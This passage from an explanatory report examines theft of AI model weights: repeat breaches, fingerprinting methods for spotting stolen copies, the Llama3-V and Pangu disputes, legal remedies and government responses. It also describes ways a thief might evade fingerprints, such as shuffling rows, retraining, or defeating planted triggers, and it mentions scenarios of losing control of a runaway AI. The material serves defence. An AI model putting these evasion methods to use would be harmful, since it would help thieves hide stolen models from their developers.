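The first theft can make the second more rewarding as well as easier. A thief who already has one stolen model running has suitable machines, people who know how to use them, and serving code that may need only small changes for the developer's next model. In the toy model with a four-month lead, cutting the delay from two months to two weeks raises the share of value left from 25% to 77%. A big change in the new model's design would reduce this benefit, but the thief still has a stronger reason to attack again than a newcomer has to attack for the first time.

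### Better defences and recycled loot

A breach can also make a company safer, because managers who ignored warnings may pay attention to an actual theft. DSIT found that 61% of affected businesses took some action after their most disruptive breach or attack. Among those where it had a material outcome, such as lost files or money, 83% took action and 14% did nothing, but only 41% made technical changes.

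The best evidence that prevention can work comes from burglary, where researchers have evaluated more than 30 projects to protect recent victims. Farrell and Pease report that new locks and watchful neighbours eliminated repeat burglaries on the Kirkholt housing estate near Manchester, and that burglary fell in 17 of the 24 projects for which they show results. Simply copying Kirkholt's methods often didn't work elsewhere, and telling victims they were at risk was not enough unless somebody also fitted the locks.

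A high repeat rate among AI developers wouldn't show that their responses to earlier breaches had failed. Suppose that each firm in the earlier example halves its own risk after a breach. About 14% of the breached firms would be breached again the next year, while 7.5% of the other firms would have their first breach. The previously breached firms would still look almost twice as unsafe, even though their responses had made every one of them safer.

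Counts of repeat attacks can also include attacks that never happened. A seller who relists old files as new makes it look as if there was a second breach, which may be what happened to Mistral in September 2026. Sellers have a reason to do this, since newly stolen files should sell for more than files that other criminals have had for months. A journalist or researcher who counts forum announcements will then count one theft twice. The company's denial doesn't settle the matter, because a company may not know about a second breach or may not want to admit it.

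Someone reselling old model weights could also retrain them on recent news to make them look like a newer model's, and most buyers would struggle to tell the difference.

Other errors make the count too low. An intruder who stays in a network for a year and copies three models will probably be recorded as one breach. Williams took eight components, but the thefts are publicly recorded as one case because one investigation uncovered them. A careful count would need to separate break-ins from items stolen, and few public sources give both numbers.

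### A thief who wants every new model

Stolen model weights lose their advantage within months, and the developer keeps producing new models. The thief's reason to return therefore grows as the stolen model ages, and it is strongest when the next model is finished but not yet public. Most of the crimes in these studies have no such schedule. A burglar may wait for the victim to replace a stolen television, but a website is equally easy to deface at any time.

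Anthropic reported that MiniMax quickly redirected its distillation to a new model, which suggests that a competitor relying on another company's model wants the latest one as soon as possible. But the report is not evidence about whether anyone could steal successive sets of weights.

The things an intruder gains from a first theft vary in how well they would last until the next model is ready.

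| What the intruder gains | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Until the developer replaces them, often within days if it notices the theft |
| A hidden way back in | Until the developer finds it or rebuilds the affected systems |
| Knowledge of people, contractors and systems | Months or years, becoming less accurate as they change |
| Machines, staff and adapted serving code | Through several models, unless the design changes a lot |
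| A helpful insider | Until the person leaves, changes their mind or gets caught |

If a developer detects the theft and responds well, the stolen credentials will probably be useless by the time the next model is ready. The thief's knowledge and equipment are more likely to remain useful. A second theft might therefore come several months after the first, around the time of a new model. Someone who looked only for further attacks in the first week would miss the connection and might conclude that the developer was simply an attractive target, even though the first theft had made the second much easier.

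A modest increase in the chance of stealing each model would matter more for a thief who keeps trying than for one who wants a single model. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each new model, independently of the others. The chance of stealing at least one of the next five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If experience from an earlier theft doubles the chance for each model to 20%, the chance of stealing at least one rises to 67%.

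Only some thieves would keep attacking the same developer. A ransom demand or a public leak alerts the developer, which will then watch for a second intrusion. A government that uses the model quietly gives no warning, and it is also the most likely to want a continuous supply of new weights. It would do best to avoid selling the weights, publishing them or demanding a ransom, because a developer unaware of the theft might never replace the stolen credentials or look for a backdoor.

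Event dependence is most dangerous after a theft that nobody has noticed, because the intruder keeps everything gained the first time and the developer has no particular reason to improve its defences. Such a developer would appear in repeat-attack statistics as having had no breaches.

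## Recognising a stolen model and acting against its holder

A developer that missed a theft may first suspect it when someone else's model behaves strangely like its own. To prove a connection, the developer needs a model fingerprint, a property that identifies a model's copies and derivatives. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, and developers can plant others. Fingerprint tests work very well when the developer can examine the suspect weights, but much less well when it can only ask the model questions.

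### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and the finished model keeps traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces in a statistical test of whether two models were trained separately. Each row of a layer's table of weights belongs to one "hidden unit", a small part of the calculation. The order of the rows doesn't affect the model's answers, provided the next table uses the same order, so it is random which unit ends up in row 1. If two companies train their models separately, row 1 of one will resemble row 1 of the other only by chance. A copy keeps the original order, even after a lot of further training.

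The test pairs every row in one model with a similar row in the other, then measures how well the two orders agree:

*r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))*

Here *h* is the number of rows and *d* is the distance between a row's position and its partner's. *r* is 1 if every row's partner is in the same position, and close to zero for unrelated models. With only 10 rows, two unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of rows, and the test combines the results from all the layers.

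The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing such a close match if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models of the same design, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values too small for the computer's usual number format. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original.

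The test also showed that the weights of miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in 2024, were derived from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The match apparently held even after the leaker had compressed the weights and a user had converted them back to full size.

A thief who knows about the first test could evade it by shuffling the rows, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second. It uses two tables in each layer whose rows must be in the same order as each other for the model to work. For each table separately, the test matches the rows in one model to the rows in the other, then checks whether the two sets of matches agree. Shuffling doesn't help the thief, because it has to move both tables' rows in the same way. Retraining single layers from scratch didn't hide the relationship either. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody can list every possible disguise,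 but it worked as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

Similar training doesn't seem to cause false positives in these tests. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same design, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Four tests at four stages of training gave 16 p-values, the lowest being 0.027. About one in 20 p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance, so one such value among 16 is unremarkable.

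The tests also treat a distilled model as unrelated to the one it imitates, because its training starts from its own random weights. A match is therefore evidence of copied weights, and a rival couldn't explain the match by admitting to distillation. The lack of a match wouldn't rule out distillation.

### How often the tests are wrong

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight fingerprinting methods on 149 models. The table shows five of the methods. The first column of figures gives the share of derivatives each method caught when its threshold allowed 1% of unrelated models to trigger a false alarm. The other columns give the probability that the method scores a derivative above an unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

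| Method | What it compares | Derivatives caught | After further training | After merging | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HuRef | Weights | 94% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| REEF | Internal activity | 63% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MET | Answers | 36% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| TRAP | Answers | 23% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Even the best of these would be risky for screening large numbers of models. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 models, one of which is a stolen copy. With a 1% false alarm rate, about 10 of the others will be wrongly flagged. PDF would almost certainly flag the copy too, but each flagged model would have only a 9% chance of being stolen. With MET, the chance is about 3%. The developer would have to set a much stricter threshold or follow up with a test like Zhu and colleagues', whose much lower p-values make a chance match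 far less likely.

Heavy retraining doesn't reliably remove a fingerprint from the weights. *SELF* (2025) describes a method that still recognised Llama 2 7B after further training had badly degraded the model's performance. A thief would gain little by damaging a model that much to hide its origin. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based fingerprints became clearly weaker in some heavily retrained models, while a newer method, TrFP, stayed almost unchanged.

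The models in these benchmarks are small. The largest in Shao and colleagues' benchmark had 14 billion weights, as did the largest in *Stemma* (2026), a more recent benchmark for tests that use only a model's answers. Kimi K3 is 200 times as large. Weight-based tests should work better on larger models because there are more rows to compare, but this is untested.

### Working from the answers

A thief who runs the model as a service can prevent the developer from inspecting the weights, so the developer has to identify the model from its answers. Ordinary similarity isn't enough, because models trained on much the same text often give similar answers, and further training can make a stolen model answer quite differently from the original.

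*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data as a better clue to a model's origin. Developers normally shuffle their data, and a model retains slightly more of the text from late in training than from early on. The developer can check whether the suspect model predicts the later passages better than the earlier ones. An unrelated model should not show this pattern, because the developer's order was random.

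This test worked on more than 40 derivatives of models with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower. The test needs the suspect model's probabilities for each word. A service may not reveal these, but the developer can estimate them from repeated answers. The test also requires the developer to have kept a record of the training order.

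Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text without access to the model that wrote it. In one method, the developer repeats the last part of its model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, and checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. A few hundred tokens of text can be enough, but for a model that cost $300 million to train, repeating the last 1% would cost around $3 million each time. A cheaper method requires no retraining but uses several hundred thousand tokens.

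### Secret triggers

The developer can make a stolen model easier to recognise by planting a secret reply in it before any theft. Banerjee suggests a passphrase that triggers special behaviour in the model. The developer can then type the passphrase into a suspect service and check whether that behaviour appears.

If an unrelated model gives one of these secret replies once in 1,000 tries, a developer with 10 triggers can work out the chance of a coincidence. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the 10 triggers match, so the probability of at least five matches is roughly

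*252 × 0.001⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹³*

or 2.5 in 10 trillion. That is overwhelming evidence, but only if the rate really is 1 in 1,000 and the matches are independent. Some planted replies are fairly natural. In one scheme, the model answers "Deutsch" when someone asks for Germany's official language, which an unrelated model might also do. At a rate of 1 in 10, the chance of at least five matches rises to about 1 in 600, and a developer that tested 1,000 unrelated models should expect one or two false accusations.

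*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often 14 public models without the planted replies gave the secret reply anyway. Most did so with a probability well below 1 in 10, and about 10 triggers were enough to separate marked models from unmarked ones fairly well. *CTCC* (2025) spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation. The trigger worked every time in marked models and never in unmarked ones. None of 5,000 ordinary prompts set it off by accident, but a test of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.06%, or 600 accidental replies per million requests. At that rate, users might discover the secret.

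Planted replies can survive ordinary changes to a model. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they mostly survived compression and further training on two public datasets. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), however, two older schemes often failed after further training or a change in the model's instructions. In both studies the researchers were testing a new scheme of their own, and none of these changes was a determined attempt to hide a theft. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile host could defeat ten recent schemes that rely on a model's answers while keeping the model useful to customers. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence that a model was not stolen.

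The suspect service might also reply correctly because it is forwarding questions to the developer's own model through a paid or stolen account, which is less serious than running a stolen copy. The developer can check this by searching its logs for the secret phrase at the time of the test. If the phrase is there, the problem is probably access theft or unauthorised resale, and the developer can close the account.

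The developer also has to convince other people that it chose the triggers in advance. A dishonest company could question a rival's model, note some unusual replies and then claim to have planted them. One safeguard is to deposit a hash of the trigger list with a third party before releasing the model. The hash reveals nothing useful about the list, but anyone can later use it to check that the list hasn't changed.

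### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In late May 2024 two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Within days, a post on Hugging Face titled *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work* accused them of copying a model from the Chinese company ModelBest. The writer said the two models had the same structure and code, and that the Llama3-V team had deleted an earlier complaint.

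Shared code doesn't prove shared weights. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) describes more telling evidence. ModelBest's researchers had spent months scanning and labelling ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips and hadn't published the data, yet Llama3-V could read the characters and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. The unpublished data worked like a planted trigger, although nobody had intended it as one.

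BestHub, a weak source that republishes other material, gives figures for a test of Llama3-V and MiniCPM on 1,000 bamboo-slip images. Llama3-V got 236 wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, with 182 images in both lists. Independent errors would have overlapped on about 46 images. Two unrelated models would share more errors than that because some images are harder than others, but difficulty alone would hardly explain how often these two made the same mistake. BestHub reports that they gave identical answers on 87% of the images, or 870. Both were right on only 752, so they must have given the same wrong answer on about 118.

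According to BestHub, the team first argued that its work predated MiniCPM and that it had reused only the tokenizer. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that Garg and Sharma then apologised, admitted that their architecture was "very similar" and said they had taken the model down. ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024) adds that the two students said Aljadery had written the code and that they had lost contact with him.

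MiniCPM's weights were already public, so the dispute was about credit, and it ended in about a week without going to court. The accused had published the model under their own names and had reputations to protect. A developer would have neither advantage against an anonymous holder of stolen weights.

### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, someone using the name HonestAGI, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Pangu was derived from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns in the two models' attention weights, which relate the words of a text to each other. Huawei's published code also contained a leftover copyright notice from Alibaba's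 Qwen team.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, and pointed to important innovations of its own. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend hardware and had followed the relevant rules when using other people's open-source code. The Decoder notes that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives.

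Huawei's answer explains the copyright notice, since a company can borrow code without borrowing weights. The correlation is harder to judge. The method behind it appears to be PDF, which outperformed every other method in Shao and colleagues' benchmark. But a correlation of 0.927 isn't a p-value, so it is persuasive only if we know how high the figure goes for unrelated models, especially ones with similar designs and training methods.

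The alleged copying would also have required expanding a 14-billion-weight model to 72 billion and dividing parts of it into experts, which is unlike anything in Shao and colleagues' benchmark. Zhu and colleagues' second test would be a better way to settle the question, because it can compare models with different designs and look for shared parts. On the evidence above, the accusation is plausible but unproven.

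Both disputes began because the accused published a model that others could download and examine, so they are poor guides to what would happen after a secret theft.

### Models that nobody can test

If a government steals a model and uses it only on its own machines, the developer has no weights to compare and no service to query, so even a fingerprinting test with a perfect score would be useless. Shao and colleagues do not study how to find a suspect model, and neither do most fingerprinting researchers.

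The thief may still release text that the model wrote, such as phishing emails or propaganda. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method could in principle link that text to the developer's model. But anyone with a subscription can produce text with the same model, so a match wouldn't show that somebody had stolen the weights. A match would be stronger evidence if the developer hadn't yet released the model, because only staff, outside testers and people with stolen access could have produced the text without the weights.

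Otherwise the developer depends on ordinary investigation. An employee of the thief might talk, or police might seize a server with a suspicious file on it. Investigators could then use the weight tests to find out within hours whose model they had. They could also compare the copy with versions the developer saved during training, which might show roughly when the theft took place.

### Going after the holder

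A match between two sets of weights shows that one model descends from the other, but it doesn't identify the thief. By the time the developer finds a copy, it may have passed through a broker and several buyers. Later holders can be liable under US trade-secret law if they knew, or had good reason to know, that the secret was stolen, so the developer would need evidence of what the holder knew as well as evidence about the model. A buyer who paid an anonymous forum seller for "Claude weights" would struggle to claim ignorance. A company that hired a contractor to build a model and unknowingly received a disguised copy would have a better defence.

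Publishing the stolen weights weakens the developer's legal position because trade-secret law protects only secrets. The original thief is still responsible for the damage, but after a torrent has circulated for months, it is hard to argue that a new downloader must treat the weights as a secret. The developer therefore has a legal reason to act quickly, in addition to the practical reasons that apply to takedowns.

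Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so a developer could still use it against people who download a leaked model, but only if it covers the weights. That is uncertain, because copyright protects human creative work and training software sets each weight automatically. People make creative choices about the data and the design, but it isn't clear that those choices make the resulting numbers their work. The code that comes with a model is easier to protect, so a developer whose serving code leaked along with its weights might do better to base its complaint on the code.

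Winning in court may also achieve little if the holder's staff, money and machines are all in another country. The developer could still put pressure on anyone the holder relies on in the developer's own country, such as a cloud company, a payment service or business customers. That could hurt a company that sells access to the model, but it would probably have less effect on a foreign intelligence service, which doesn't need customers.

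### What a government could do

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government might handle a theft by a foreign state. In its scenario, an American developer has a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and pauses further work because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign government steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. It might lose control of them, or keep control and use them to attack other countries.

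Wasil and colleagues describe what the government should do in the first 48 hours after a developer loses control of its own AI, but for stolen weights they mostly propose ways to prevent the theft. They argue that the government would have few options afterwards because nobody can "unrelease" the weights, and that it might need an agreement among everyone who holds a copy. Such an agreement would be hard to reach with one rival government and close to impossible after a public leak.

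Before the theft, the government could lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker or disrupt its hacking operations. It could also require developers to do the most dangerous research in a secure national laboratory, on computers with no outside connection. These steps depend on intelligence that an attack is coming. Wasil and colleagues point out that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, when knowing about it is less useful.

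They also recommend written plans for particular emergencies, with agreed triggers for action, and regular drills to test them. Government inspectors inside AI companies and a staffed hotline would make officials more likely to hear about a theft, which a developer might otherwise keep quiet to protect its reputation.

The scenario involves a far more dangerous model than a criminal's hacking assistant, and it depends on assumptions about runaway AI progress that many researchers dispute. For a less extreme theft, Wasil and colleagues may be too pessimistic about what a government could do afterwards. If the stolen model is mainly useful for hacking, the developer and the government could use the original to search important software for the flaws the thief is likely to find, and get them fixed first. Because a stolen model's lead lasts only months, warning software makers early might prevent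 much of the damage even if nobody ever found the thief.

Officials could also ask cloud companies to look for customers, or intruders, who suddenly start running a very large model on rented machines. This would work best against thieves without their own data centres.
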